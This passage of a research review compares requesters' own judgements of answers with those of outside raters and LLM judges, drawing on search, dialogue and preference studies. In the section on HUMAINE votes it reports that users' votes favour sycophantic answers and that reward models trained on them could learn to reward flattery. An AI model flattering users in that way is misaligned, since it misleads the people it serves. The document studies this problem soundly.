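The last experiment comes closest to the problem of the boiler email, because the worse set of results came from a slightly different query, which is much like answering the wrong reading of a request. For the query "Chase Freedom Mastercard double warranty", the worse set was what Google returned for "Chase Freedom double warranty". Outsiders needed almost 80% more judgements than owners to detect the difference. In the first experiment, the outsiders' main weakness was that they more often had no preference, but in the last they more often chose the worse set.

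The differences in mean score were still small, between 0.003 and 0.049 on a scale from −1 to +1. One reason may be the scoring, which defined "better" as better on average according to Google's ranking. An owner who correctly preferred a lower-ranked page for her own purpose counted as wrong, which would make owners look less accurate than they were. Memory could have made them look more accurate, because they had already searched Google for their queries and might have recognised its real top ten. Chouldechova and Mease tried to rule this out in the first experiment by using two sets that both differed from the real results, and the owners still did better.

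The sixth experiment tested a real change that Google was considering. Outsiders rated it fairly negatively, while owners were roughly neutral. Measurements from live traffic were also relatively neutral, so they matched the owners' ratings more closely. This was the only experiment that compared both groups with what ordinary users did. It is the hardest to assess, because the researchers could not reveal the change or the traffic data, and they admitted that this made their argument unconvincing to readers.

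### Outsiders who have the need in writing

Wakeling, Halvey and colleagues (2016), in *A Comparison of Primary and Secondary Relevance Judgements for Real-Life Topics*, gave outsiders much more information than a query. Twenty people, mostly staff and students at the University of Sheffield, each described two searches they had recently made or were about to make. One was closed, meaning it probably had a single clear answer, and the other was open. The participants wrote down what they were looking for, why they wanted it and what would make a page relevant, in about 86 words on average. For eight of these people, five other participants judged the same 15 web pages per search as the searcher did, marking each one relevant or not relevant.

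The outsiders agreed with the owner 79% of the time overall, 84% for closed searches and 75% for open ones. Given how often each group marked pages relevant, they would have agreed about half the time by chance. The outsiders' median rating of their own knowledge of the topic was 1 out of 7, compared with 6 for the owners. Yet outsiders who knew more about a topic did not agree with its owner significantly more often.

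This is the best evidence here that outside judges can do well, at least when they have a written description of what the requester meant. It is unclear how much the description helped, because no group judged the pages from the search terms alone. Experiments that add or withhold context test this directly.

Outsiders who had the description still struggled to decide how literally to take it. One marked a page as relevant because it seemed likely to be useful, although it lacked the film release dates the owner had asked for. Some owners were also unsure whether to judge by what they had wanted or by what they had written. Judging by the written description would have brought them closer to the outsiders. Owners also sometimes considered whether a page told them anything new, which an outsider could not know.

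### Conversations judged by users and by observers

A search judge sees much the same results page as the searcher, but a transcript only partly conveys the user's experience of taking part in a conversation. In 2022, Lee and colleagues published HALIE, an evaluation framework that contrasted users' experience of interactive language models with third-party measures of quality.

In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from users and from outside observers for some of the same conversations. Thirty-nine crowd workers held 314 conversations with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1. In half, the worker described an emotional experience, and in the other half they asked about an assigned topic, such as the piano. Afterwards the worker answered several questions on a scale of 1 to 5, including how much they liked the conversation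 and how closely the system's style matched their own. For 96 of the conversations, three observers read the transcript and answered the same questions as if they were the user.

The researchers used rank correlation to measure how well the ratings matched. A correlation of 1 means two sets of ratings put the conversations in the same order, and 0 means they have no relationship.

| Ratings compared | Emotional conversations | Topic conversations |
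|---|---|---|
| User's liking and observers' estimate of it | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| User's and observers' ratings of style match | −0.28 | 0.01 |
| User's liking and user's own rating of style match | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| User's liking and observers' rating of style match | −0.19 | 0.19 |

(The paper's text gives 0.28 instead of 0.19 for the last figure, which would still be weak.) A developer who relied on the observers would conclude that matching a user's style hardly matters, while the users' own ratings suggest it matters a great deal. But the users' figures may overstate the effect, because the same person gave both ratings right after the conversation, and someone who enjoyed it may rate everything about it highly.

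In one conversation about a tax return, the user rated the style match 2, while the observers rated it 4.33 on average. The user began formally, the system replied with "Ah" and "huh", and the user then became more casual. Numaya and colleagues suggest that the user noticed having to adapt, while the observers noticed that the two styles ended up similar.

The observers mainly lacked the experience of taking part in the conversation. There was little hidden intent for them to miss, because the users had no practical task to complete and did not choose the topic in half the conversations. The observers also disagreed a lot among themselves, which lowers any correlation with the users' ratings. Their agreement was below 0.25 on every question, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

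In the topic conversations, observers' ratings of the system's consistency, which they could check in the text, correlated more strongly with how much the user liked the conversation (0.47) than their direct estimates of the user's liking did (0.35). In the emotional conversations, the correlation for consistency ratings was only 0.17, so this may not hold generally.

### Agreement with one another and agreement with the requester

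Many evaluations have no ratings from the requester, so researchers report how often outside raters agree with one another. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) measured this agreement in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* Crowd workers read 200 dialogues in which one person recommended films to another, and rated each dialogue on 18 qualities from the perspective of the person seeking a film. After quality checks, ratings from 117 workers remained, about five for each dialogue.

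The researchers estimated reliability, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between dialogues and not from differences between raters. For the average of k raters it is

D / (D + E/k)

where D is the variance between dialogues and E is the variance due to raters, including how strict each one is. For a single rater, reliability ranged from 0.12 for how human the recommender seemed to 0.30 for accuracy and satisfaction. Averaging about five raters increased these to 0.41 and 0.69. Müller and colleagues therefore recommend using several raters for each dialogue.

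The study has no ratings from the film seekers, so it can show whether outside raters agree but not whether they are right. Accuracy was among the qualities on which raters agreed most, although only the seeker could really know whether a film suited them. The raters may have inferred accuracy from how well the conversation seemed to go. Müller and colleagues found that ratings of many separate qualities rose and fell together. They call this a halo effect, in which raters form one overall impression and apply it to every quality. If a smooth conversation gives every reader the same favourable impression, they will agree about the recommendations without knowing whether the films suited the seeker.

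A simple model shows why more raters cannot solve this. Suppose outside rater j gives answer i the score

t_i + s_i + e_ij

where t_i is the score the requester would give, s_i is an error all the outside raters share and e_ij is that rater's own error. If everyone assumes that the tenant wants a friendly email, that mistake belongs to s. Averaging many raters removes e but leaves s untouched, and the reliability formula counts both t and s as genuine differences between answers. So reliability approaches 1 as the number of raters grows, however large the shared error is.

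Suppose a rater's score is the sum of the requester's score, an error that all raters share, and a personal error, and that these three parts are unrelated and vary equally. The average scores of two separate panels of five raters would then correlate at 0.91 with each other, but only at 0.67 with the requester's scores. Even with unlimited raters, the correlation with the requester's scores would reach only 0.71. Low agreement is also hard to interpret on its own, because raters' average can still be accurate if their personal errors are large but they share none. *Considering assessor agreement in IR evaluation* notes that crowdsourcing projects often treat agreement as a sign of quality, without systematic verification that the two go together.

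Wakeling's data allow a partial check because they include the owners' judgements. If each outsider had independently had a 79% chance of matching the owner on every page, a majority vote of five would have matched the owner about 93% of the time. The vote actually matched the owner 79% of the time, no better than individual outsiders did. The outsiders therefore tended to make errors on the same pages, either because they shared a misreading or because those pages were borderline. The second explanation is plausible, since the outsiders agreed with one another no more than they agreed with the owner.

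Research on emotion shows more clearly that observers can agree with one another but not with the person they are judging, though it concerns feelings and not requests. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) cites earlier studies in which observers consistently agreed more with each other than with the speaker. In one set of unscripted monologues, observers' ratings of how positive the speaker felt agreed only moderately with the speaker's own (0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement), and their ratings of how excited the speaker felt did not agree at all (−0.04). Agreement was much higher in a set of acted conversations, at 0.78 for positivity and 0.56 for excitement. Those speakers had rated themselves after watching their own recordings, so they had the same evidence as the observers.

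### Whether errors cancel when people compare whole systems

A developer might reply that individual misjudgements hardly matter because evaluations combine thousands of judgements. If raters' misreadings favour one assistant on some requests and its rival on others, the errors could cancel out and the better assistant would still win.

Search research gives this reply considerable support. Chouldechova and Mease, and also Wakeling and colleagues, summarise an early study by Ellen Voorhees that used data from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. People who had written the topics often judged documents differently from people who hadn't, but this had no meaningful effect on which search systems scored higher. Wakeling and colleagues point out that those topics did not necessarily come from anyone's real need. *Variations in Relevance Judgments (2025)* re-annotated another TREC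 collection with two further judges per topic, and again found low agreement between judges but a stable ranking of systems.

The first five experiments by Chouldechova and Mease also fit this pattern. Outsiders chose the better results on average in all five, so their main disadvantage was that detecting a difference took more of their judgements. The number needed is proportional to 1/m², where m is the mean score, so if outsiders' confusion halves m, four times as many judgements make up for it. But in the sixth experiment, outsiders saw a clear decline where owners saw little change. More judgements from the same outsiders would only have made the evaluators more confident in a conclusion that the owners did not share.

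Raters' errors therefore cancel out only if they are unrelated to the systems being compared. For example, raters who all settle on one reading of each request will repeatedly vote against clarifying questions. That error always favours an assistant that drafts at once over one that asks first, so adding more requests does not remove it.

Training makes this kind of error more likely. If raters share a misreading, an assistant trained on their preferences will learn to cater to it, and that will be part of what separates the assistant from its rivals. Search researchers face a similar risk when they develop systems against a fixed set of judgements. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* warns that a system that does worse when different judges assess it may have overfitted to the preferences of the original ones. The researchers also scored human judges by treating their assessments as search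 results, and the best systems already did about as well as those judges on the study's collection.

Even a correct ranking of systems reflects average performance and may not identify the best assistant for a particular person. Chouldechova and Mease showed everyone the same search results. They expected the gap between owners and outsiders to widen once search engines tailored results to a person's location, history and contacts, perhaps so much that outsiders' judgements would become useless for many experiments. The same concern applies to an assistant that draws on a tenant's earlier conversations, because a rater who sees only her latest request cannot tell whether the personal details in the draft are right.

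## Comparisons between requesters and language models used as judges

An LLM judge is usually given only the request and two answers, as the contractor was in the boiler example. But it was trained on far more emails to landlords than any contractor has read, so it may better predict what people who write such requests usually want. Several studies test whether that is enough to match the requester's own judgement.

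### Problems that the user had to point out

Chatbot users often complain about an answer in their next message, for instance that they said Tuesday, not Thursday. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) used such complaints to test an LLM judge. A model revised the criticised answer twice, once with the complaint and once without it. The judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose between the revisions without seeing the complaint. Earlier researchers had made similar comparisons, found that revisions made without feedback scored better, and concluded that user feedback was too noisy to be very useful.

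The researchers took 1,000 complaints from ShareLM, an open collection of real conversations. They also made 2,000 artificial cases from 500 difficult requests, mostly about programming and mathematics. For each request, a model wrote four flawed versions of a good answer, each with a different kind of error, such as swapping cause and effect or deleting a crucial detail, and a complaint to match each version. Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B made the revisions.

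Seeing the complaint clearly helped the models address it. The researchers measured this by showing the complaint to the judge model and asking whether each revision dealt with it. On the real conversations, Gemini's success rate rose from 70% when it revised without the complaint to 89% when it revised with it, and Qwen's rose from 26% to 53%. On the planted errors, Gemini's rate rose from 86% to 96% and Qwen's from 49% to 81%. But when the same judge model compared the revisions without seeing the complaint, it preferred those written without the complaint in every setting except Qwen's revisions of planted errors.

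That preference may be right, because an uninformed revision may also fix the problem and be better in other ways. The researchers therefore looked separately at the cases where only the informed revision fixed the problem.

| Source of the complaint | Model that revised | Judge chose the informed revision, all cases | Judge chose it where only it fixed the problem | Number of such cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
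| Real users | Gemini 3 Flash | 32.5% | 34.0% | 215 |
| Real users | Qwen3-8B | 35.0% | 54.0% | 274 |
| Planted errors | Gemini 3 Flash | 27.2% | 54.6% | 205 |
| Planted errors | Qwen3-8B | 51.2% | 80.9% | 574 |

When the judge compared an original answer with a copy that differed only in the planted error, it chose the original at least 96% of the time. Two full revisions differ in many ways, and the judge seems to miss the error among the other differences. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that revisions made with a complaint more often changed the content, while those made without one more often changed the style, and they argue that the judge is biased towards style.

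A judge also tends to miss the same errors that a similar model misses when revising. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions of planted errors, it chose the correct revision 88% of the time for errors it had been able to fix unaided, but 72% of the time for errors it had fixed only with the complaint. Some errors may be harder for any model, which would produce the same pattern. Either way, a developer who uses a judge about as capable as the assistant will get the least help with problems the assistant cannot find by itself.

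The results for real users are weaker than they look. No user rated the revisions, so a model decided which ones had fixed the problem. Human annotators who checked a sample of its decisions agreed with it well on planted errors (0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) but poorly on real complaints (0.24). In the first row of the table, restricting the comparison to cases where only the informed revision worked moved the judge's choices by just 1.5 points. Either the judge gave the repair almost no weight, or the model's decisions about what counted as a repair were close to arbitrary. The annotators also could not rule out new faults in the revisions. The planted errors give better evidence, and on those the judge still failed to choose the only corrected answer in 45% of Gemini's cases.

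The study also leaves out most of what a requester might mean but not say. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to discard complaints that would not apply to every user who asked the same question, which removed about half of them. In their example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. A tenant's reply that she needed a formal notice for the council would probably have been discarded too. The experiment therefore tests whether a judge notices faults that any user would want fixed. Unstated intent should be harder to detect, because the exchange may contain no trace of it.

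### Predicting which answer a user will choose

A much larger study, HUMAINE, does include users' individual purposes, though it doesn't record them separately. People talk to two anonymous models about whatever matters to them, then choose an overall winner. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers 50,769 votes with a clear winner, from a study of 23,707 people in the United Kingdom and the United States that ran to June 2026. These participants were requesters, since they judged answers to their own messages, but they were taking part in a study and may not have needed the answers.

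Prolific tried to predict each vote from the conversations. Predictors that used measurable features such as length, structure, hedging and sycophancy, together with quality scores from an LLM, picked the winner about 66% of the time. Predictors that used numerical summaries of what the conversations were about picked the winner about 59% of the time.

The researchers then tried an LLM judge that read both conversations side by side, and also gave it the participant's reasoning from earlier votes. Accuracy changed by about a point. They also had a model explain votes whose outcomes it knew, using features such as whether the answer was personal to the user. The explanations sounded convincing, but when a model scored those features without knowing the winner, adding them made predictions of new choices 1.4 points worse.

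A participant's past reasoning may show that she likes short answers or distrusts confident ones. It is less likely to show what she wants from a new request on a different topic. The small effect therefore suggests that this summary of a person's taste adds little, but it is almost no evidence of how much a statement of her present purpose would add. Other researchers use the same kind of record more ambitiously, training judges to imitate one person.

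Prolific sells access to research participants, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that models cannot replace human raters. It also doesn't release the conversations, so others can't try to beat the 66%. However, a study by academic researchers and the Allen Institute for AI produced a similar figure. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 20,000 votes from researchers who submitted questions about scientific literature and chose the answer that better met their need. The best LLM judge, OpenAI's o3, matched 65.1% of the votes in a test set drawn from this data. Newer judges may do better, and the two figures are probably similar by coincidence, because the users, questions and judges were all different.

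### Hidden intent, taste and noise

Prolific's predictors got a third of the votes wrong. Prolific does not claim that hidden intent decided these votes, and leaves open whether they contain a signal that its methods missed or whether people would choose differently if asked again.

Most of the misses were close calls, where the two conversations scored similarly on everything the researchers could measure. Prolific suggests such votes may depend on whether an answer fitted the person's situation, committed to a recommendation or stayed good across turns. Only fit with the person's situation resembles hidden intent, and an LLM can sometimes detect it, since answers that an LLM rated as better grounded in the user's situation won more often.

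The repeat test described earlier would help to separate noise from missed information. Let p be the probability that a participant chooses the first answer on any given occasion. Someone who knew p could predict her vote correctly with probability max(p, 1 − p). She would make the same choice twice with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

which is never greater than max(p, 1 − p). Averaged over all votes, the rate at which people repeat their choices is therefore a minimum for the accuracy that a perfectly informed predictor could reach. If participants repeated more than 66% of their choices, the existing predictors would have to be missing something stable. At a repeat rate of 80%, a perfect predictor would be right between 80% and 89% of the time. If 66% really is the limit, people would repeat only between 55% and 66% of their choices.

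Prolific plans such a test but hasn't run it. Evidence from other settings is mixed. In SciArena, Zhao and colleagues found that annotators' judgements were stable when they rated answers again after at least two weeks, which suggests that the judges there were missing real information. But an earlier study found that search assessors who saw a document a second time gave it the same label only 52% of the time. Those assessors were grading single documents, and a grade may shift more easily than a choice between two answers.

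Prolific offers another argument for a natural limit, based on two percentages that measure different things. Participants rated the models on four qualities and chose a winner, and a single underlying factor explained 65% of the variation in all five judgements. Prolific thinks it is probably no coincidence that this figure is close to the 66% accuracy. But random guessing would explain none of the variation and still get half the votes right, so there is no reason to expect the two percentages to match.

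Even with a high repeat rate, the judge could be missing information about something other than intent. Some participants complained that a model was very slow or sent its answer one word at a time, which a judge cannot see in the finished text. Others may have a lasting preference for a certain tone. To isolate intent, researchers would need to have participants write down what they wanted before seeing any answer, then test whether those statements improved the judge's predictions.

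### Users' votes also reward flattery

A judge that predicted every vote would also reproduce the users' weaknesses. Prolific had a model score each conversation for sycophancy and compared the scores with the votes. After adjusting for each model's overall strength, the more sycophantic side won slightly more often, with an odds ratio of 1.12 per standard deviation of difference in sycophancy (95% interval 1.10 to 1.15). In an otherwise even contest, a one-standard-deviation difference raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 53%. A one-standard-deviation difference in how well the answer achieved the user's goal raises it to about 56% (odds ratio 1.28).

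The effect is small but worrying for training, because the sycophancy scores had almost no correlation with the scores for achieving the goal (0.04). A reward model trained on these votes could learn to reward praise for its own sake. Without the adjustment for model strength, the odds ratio was 1.33, so a reward model that didn't separate sycophancy from model strength would learn a larger bonus for sycophancy. Prolific attributes the difference to weak models that happen to be sycophantic. That seems backwards, since weak models lose more often and would make flattery look less successful. The adjusted figure doesn't depend on that explanation.

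So when an LLM judge and a requester disagree about which answer was more useful, the judge may be right. This matters more when a user asks whether a business plan is any good and hopes to hear yes than it does for the tenant's email, where the tenant knows a fact that decides the choice.

### Judges that agree with one another

Developers sometimes use several LLM judges and are reassured when the judges agree. *User Perceptions vs. Proxy LLM Judges* (Wu, Kaushik and colleagues, 2026) compared five LLM judges with 94 people in the United States. GPT-5 wrote one response to each of 90 scenarios in which an assistant had to complete a task, such as replying to an email, without revealing private information. The participants rated how helpful the responses were and how well they protected privacy.

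In the terms used here, the participants were outside raters, although the researchers call them users. They each rated five randomly assigned scenarios, and they had not written the requests and did not need the replies. The study therefore compares models with other outside raters.

The participants disagreed with one another far more than the models did. On the usual agreement scale, the participants scored 0.36, while the five models, each run five times, scored 0.78 together. Each model's own runs agreed with one another at 0.88 or above. For helpfulness, one model gave identical ratings across its five runs in 99% of scenarios, while the participants were unanimous in 6%.

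The models' average ratings correlated with the participants' average ratings at between 0.24 and 0.68, depending on the model and the question. Disagreement among the participants explains part of the gap from a perfect correlation. If a single participant's reliability is roughly 0.36, the reliability formula from the study of film recommendations gives about 0.74 for the average of five participants. Even a judge that knew the true average opinion would then correlate with the observed average at only about 0.86. The best result is therefore fairly good, but the worst is too low for disagreement alone to explain.

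The models had all the information they needed to avoid some of their errors, which had nothing to do with taste. In one scenario, Emily asked for tips on finding a job and the response told her about someone else's interview. Four of the five participants noticed that it didn't answer her, but all five models rated it as helpful in every run. In another scenario, which contained credit card details, one model found no sensitive financial information.

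The narrow range of the models' ratings is a separate problem. Some participants thought it was fine to include children's names in a message to a childcare organisation, and others did not. A real requester could hold either view, so a judge that always gives the same rating hides that the right answer depends on who is asking. Similarly, every rater in the boiler example adopts one reading. Wu and colleagues suggest that for questions of this kind, judges should represent the range of likely opinions instead of giving one consistent score.

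Adding more judges doesn't restore the range if they share the same assumptions. In the privacy study, combining all 25 ratings from the five models gave only weak to moderate correlations with the participants' ratings. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of people's preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, tested a majority vote of eight LLM judges. In two sets of results, the vote matched the human verdict (a preference for one answer or the other, or a tie) 47.9% and 50.4% of the time. One small model that the researchers had trained on human preferences did better, at 50.5% and 55.8%.

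### A judge calibrated on searchers' own labels

The most favourable evidence comes from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. In *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023) started with labels from people who had made the searches themselves. These searchers, who included members of the public as well as employees and contractors doing their normal work, marked results as good, neutral or bad at or near the time they needed them. The researchers used the labels to build about 2.5 million pairs in which a searcher had preferred one result to the other, and chose the instructions with which GPT-4 best reproduced those preferences.

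The table shows how each group of labellers compared with Bing's typical crowd workers.

| Labeller | Accuracy relative to typical crowd workers | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Best crowd workers | +19% | 5 times |
| Microsoft employees | +24% | 8 times |
| GPT-4 with the chosen instructions | +28% | One twentieth |

Thomas and colleagues also retrained part of Bing's ranking system on the model's labels, and they say this produced about six months' worth of improvement in one step. The gain is evidence that the labels were useful in practice, because it appeared in the search system and not only in a comparison of judges.

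The searchers' labels were essential because small changes in the wording of the model's instructions had large effects that nobody could have predicted from reading them. On a public collection of search topics, where the person who wrote each topic had also labelled the documents, the researchers tried 42 rewordings of the same instructions. The agreement score with those labels ranged from 0.50 to 0.72. A small set of reliable labels was enough to identify the best version, and the choice held up on new material. When the researchers picked the best rewording on half of the documents, it beat the original instructions on the other half in 989 of 1,000 random splits.

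Labels from searchers can also expose a misreading that all the other labellers share. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a searcher who types a query only to reach a particular website. If crowd workers don't realise this, they all fail to reward the result that takes her there. Averaging their labels can't reduce this kind of shared error, but calibrating on requesters' labels can.

The Bing result can be reconciled with HUMAINE because the two studies measured different things. Thomas and colleagues compared GPT-4 with other outsiders but did not report absolute accuracy on the searchers' preferences. Prolific measured absolute accuracy but did not test how well another person would have predicted the votes. An LLM judge could therefore predict requesters' choices better than most human outsiders and still get about a third of them wrong.

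Bing's task was also easier. The researchers note that web pages resemble the text GPT-4 learned from and that the searches required no personal or company information. The email to the landlord depends on such information. Bing also kept its best instructions private, so other researchers can try the method on public collections but cannot repeat the central comparison. No independent replication against real searchers' labels appears to have been published.

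Bing's collection of labels included descriptions of what searchers needed, along with details such as their location and the date. It is hard to tell how much the descriptions helped. On the public collection, adding a short description of the topic raised agreement by only 0.01, and a longer account of which documents would count as relevant raised it by 0.06. Asking the model to score topic and trustworthiness separately before giving an overall score raised it by 0.21. But the queries in that collection were already fairly explicit, such as one about the achievements of the Hubble telescope, so the descriptions had little to add. Thomas and colleagues expect their labels to be less accurate for ordinary searches, which come without a description of what the searcher needs.

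## Experiments that give the rater the missing context

An experiment can separate missing context from other reasons raters and requesters disagree, such as taste. Researchers show two groups of raters the same request and answers, and tell one group more about the requester. For the boiler email, half the raters would see only the tenant's sentence and the two drafts. The other half would also learn that she has phoned three times and plans a complaint. If clearly more of the second group choose the formal notice, the extra information caused the difference.

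Raters who lack context tend to supply their own. In the search study *Variations in Relevance Judgments*, annotators wrote down the intent they had assumed behind each query. One annotator assumed that "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder) came from someone whose sibling has the condition. Some texts that one annotator had labelled irrelevant were perfectly relevant under the intent another annotator had assumed.

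### Follow-up questions added to benchmark queries

In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) ran a large version of this experiment with 3,580 queries from five collections that developers use to compare assistants. GPT-4o sorted the queries by what they leave unspecified, and could give a query several labels.

| Type of query | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs? | 76.2% |
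| Closed-ended | What is the capital of France? | 27.5% |
| Subjective | Who is the greatest philosopher from the 20th century? | 18.7% |
| Incomplete | What is the best team in the league? | 18.3% |
| Ambiguous | What is a transformer? | 1.9% |

Very few queries had two distinct meanings. The boiler request would probably count as open-ended. But many open-ended queries have a good answer that suits nearly everyone, so the researchers also asked three models whether context would help answer each query. They kept the 1,881 queries (53%) for which all three answered yes.

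The models then wrote the context as follow-up questions with possible answers. For a request for a five-day Swiss itinerary, the questions covered the budget, the preferred activities and who was travelling. Each query had about nine questions, and GPT-4o chose one answer to each so that the answers together described a consistent person. Crowd workers who checked a sample considered about 76% of the questions important and about 90% of the answer sets realistic.

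Malaviya and colleagues compared three settings. In the first, neither the assistants nor the raters saw the context. In the second, only the raters saw it. In the third, the assistants also saw it before answering. The first two settings use answers written without context, so comparing them isolates the effect of showing it to the raters. For each of 100 queries, three people compared the answers from each of three pairs of assistants in every setting, which gave 2,700 ratings in total. Five LLM judges also compared each pair.

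The researchers measured agreement as the share of votes that matched the most common vote on each query. When only the raters gained context, agreement among human raters rose from 66–71% to 71–75%, depending on the pair of assistants, and agreement among LLM judges rose from 64–73% to 75–81%. Only the gains among LLM judges were statistically significant. When the assistants also had the context, agreement among human raters reached 74–76%, and the gain was significant for one pair.

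Raters without context agreed little more than random voters would. Three raters who voted at random, calling a tie 10% to 20% of the time, would score between 65% and 69% on this measure.

The next table shows how often each assistant won, with the first-named assistant's percentage first. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Assistants compared | Raters | No context | Raters see context | Assistants and raters see context |
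|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 40–49 | 41–51 | 53–33 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | LLM judges | 39–53 | 54–46 | 68–32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | People | 59–38 | 46–36 | 56–24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | LLM judges | 47–47 | 45–55 | 75–24 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 39–54 | 37–50 | 49–34 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | LLM judges | 55–39 | 47–53 | 64–36 |

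When only the raters gained context, the LLM judges' winner changed in all three pairs, although Claude and Llama had been almost level. The human raters' winner didn't change in any pair, though Claude's lead over Llama fell from 21 points to 9. Each human percentage comes from at most 100 queries and is uncertain by about 11 points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate shift. The human raters' winner changed in two pairs once the assistants had written new answers using the context, but that result also depends on how well each assistant used it.

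The raters' instructions may explain part of the LLM judges' change. With context, the judges had to check every follow-up answer and choose the response that incorporated more of them. People with context also had to mark each item before giving an overall preference. A checklist alone can make raters more consistent, and it favours answers that cover many points. A third group, with a checklist based only on the wording of the request, would have shown how much of the effect came from the context.

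Context also changed the reasons raters gave. GPT-4o sorted the raters' written explanations by whether they concerned surface features, such as tone, formatting and length, or content. The share of surface reasons fell by 5 to 7 percentage points when raters had context. But the content category included how well an answer fitted the context, which raters without context could not mention, so some of this fall was inevitable.

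Malaviya and colleagues also used invented contexts to find out which users an assistant's default answers suit. Gemini 1.5 Pro rated GPT-4o's answers as more relevant for people with a basic understanding of the topic than for experts, and more relevant for Western, better-off, and young or middle-aged users than for others. On a small sample, people's ratings correlated moderately with Gemini's for age (0.65) and culture (0.53) but only weakly for economic situation (0.28), so the finding about better-off users is the least secure.

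### Pairs in which context reverses the preference

Pitis and colleagues built examples in which the context always decides which answer is better, unlike the follow-up answers in the previous experiment, which did not necessarily favour either response. They used GPT-4 Turbo to write over 20,000 of these examples. Each request has two answers and two contexts, and each context favours a different answer, so a judge that ignores the context and always picks the same answer is right exactly half the time.

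One request is for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first answer mentions vitamin C and the invention of Hawaiian pizza in Canada in the 1960s. The second covers demand, sales and supply chains. If the student needs the essay for a nutrition class, the first is better, and if the student is preparing for a business competition, the second is. (Both are single paragraphs that announce an essay instead of providing one, so either student might reasonably reject both.)

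The researchers wrote each context in two forms. A scenario describes the requester's situation, such as the nutrition class. A criterion describes what the answer should contain, such as verified nutritional facts and historical data. The table shows how often each judge picked the right answer. Without context, every judge scored about 50%.

| Judge | Given the criterion | Given the scenario |
|---|---|---|
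| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| UltraRM (13B), an ordinary reward model | 87.6% | 77.3% |
| Mistral RM (7B), an ordinary reward model | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| Mistral RM after context-aware training | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| People, on 100 examples | 97.0% | 95.0% |

Every existing judge did worse with scenarios than with criteria. A criterion nearly states which answer should win, while with a scenario the judge must infer what the requester needs. For the tenant, the criterion might be "sets a deadline and asks for a written reply", and the scenario might be that she is preparing a complaint. *MiCRo* (2025) reprints similar criteria from this data. For a request to build a house layout in HTML and CSS, the criterion given as context is that the answer gives clear, easy-to-follow instructions. Requesters can usually describe their situation more easily than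 specify the ideal answer, so the scenario scores are a better guide to how judges would do in practice.

GPT-4 Turbo wrote these examples, so its 74.8% is surprisingly low. Its grading method may have lowered its result. It gave each answer a separate whole-number score out of 10, so two good answers could easily get the same score, and it didn't explain its reasoning before scoring.

Pitis and colleagues made the context-aware model by training Mistral RM on about 34,000 examples, including the training portion of their own data. Its high scores therefore partly reflect familiarity with the format. But it also learned something more general about using context, since it scored 78.7% on a test built from another group's data, compared with 67.9% for the original Mistral RM.

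A harsher test showed that judges can ignore even an explicit instruction. The researchers said they wanted bad examples and told the judges to rate poor answers higher. A judge that followed this instruction would mostly disagree with the votes in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own messages. UltraRM still agreed with 71.9% of the votes, compared with 77.1% without the instruction. GPT-4 Turbo's agreement dropped from 72.0% to 39.3%, and the context-aware model's from 77.2% to 51.8%, which is no better than chance.

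The same site allowed a test against real requesters' votes. GPT-4 guessed a context from each request and its two answers, and the judges then predicted which answer the requester had voted for. The guessed context raised the context-aware model's accuracy by less than a point, to 78.1%, and GPT-4 Turbo's by about five points, to 77.1%. When GPT-4 saw the vote before writing the context, the context-aware model reached 90.9%, but that figure is inflated because such a context can reveal the vote. A sentence of context from the requester might help more than GPT-4's guess made without seeing the vote, but this test can't show how much more.

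### What raters disagree about

These experiments show that context can change a verdict, but not how much of the disagreement in ordinary preference data comes from missing context. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looked for causes of disagreement in two sets of human ratings, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, each with at least 10,000 pairs of answers and three to five raters per pair. After setting aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences, the researchers found that raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

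They then sorted samples of these disagreements by hand. The table shows the main causes. A disagreement could have more than one.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |
| Differences between two refusals | 20% | 0% |

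Zhang and colleagues counted the request "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program) as an underspecified task, because both answers to it followed a valid reading. One answer described itself as a server, while the other showed a command prompt and waited for input.

About a fifth of disagreements therefore came from competing readings of the task, fewer than came from length. But the right length and complexity can also depend on context. The researchers attribute disagreements over complexity to answers that suit users with different backgrounds and goals. A beginner who asks about Schrödinger's cat needs a simpler explanation than a physics student. Raters who knew which of them was asking might agree, so context could probably resolve more than a fifth of disagreements. The figures also leave out misreadings that all the raters share, because those cause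 no disagreement.

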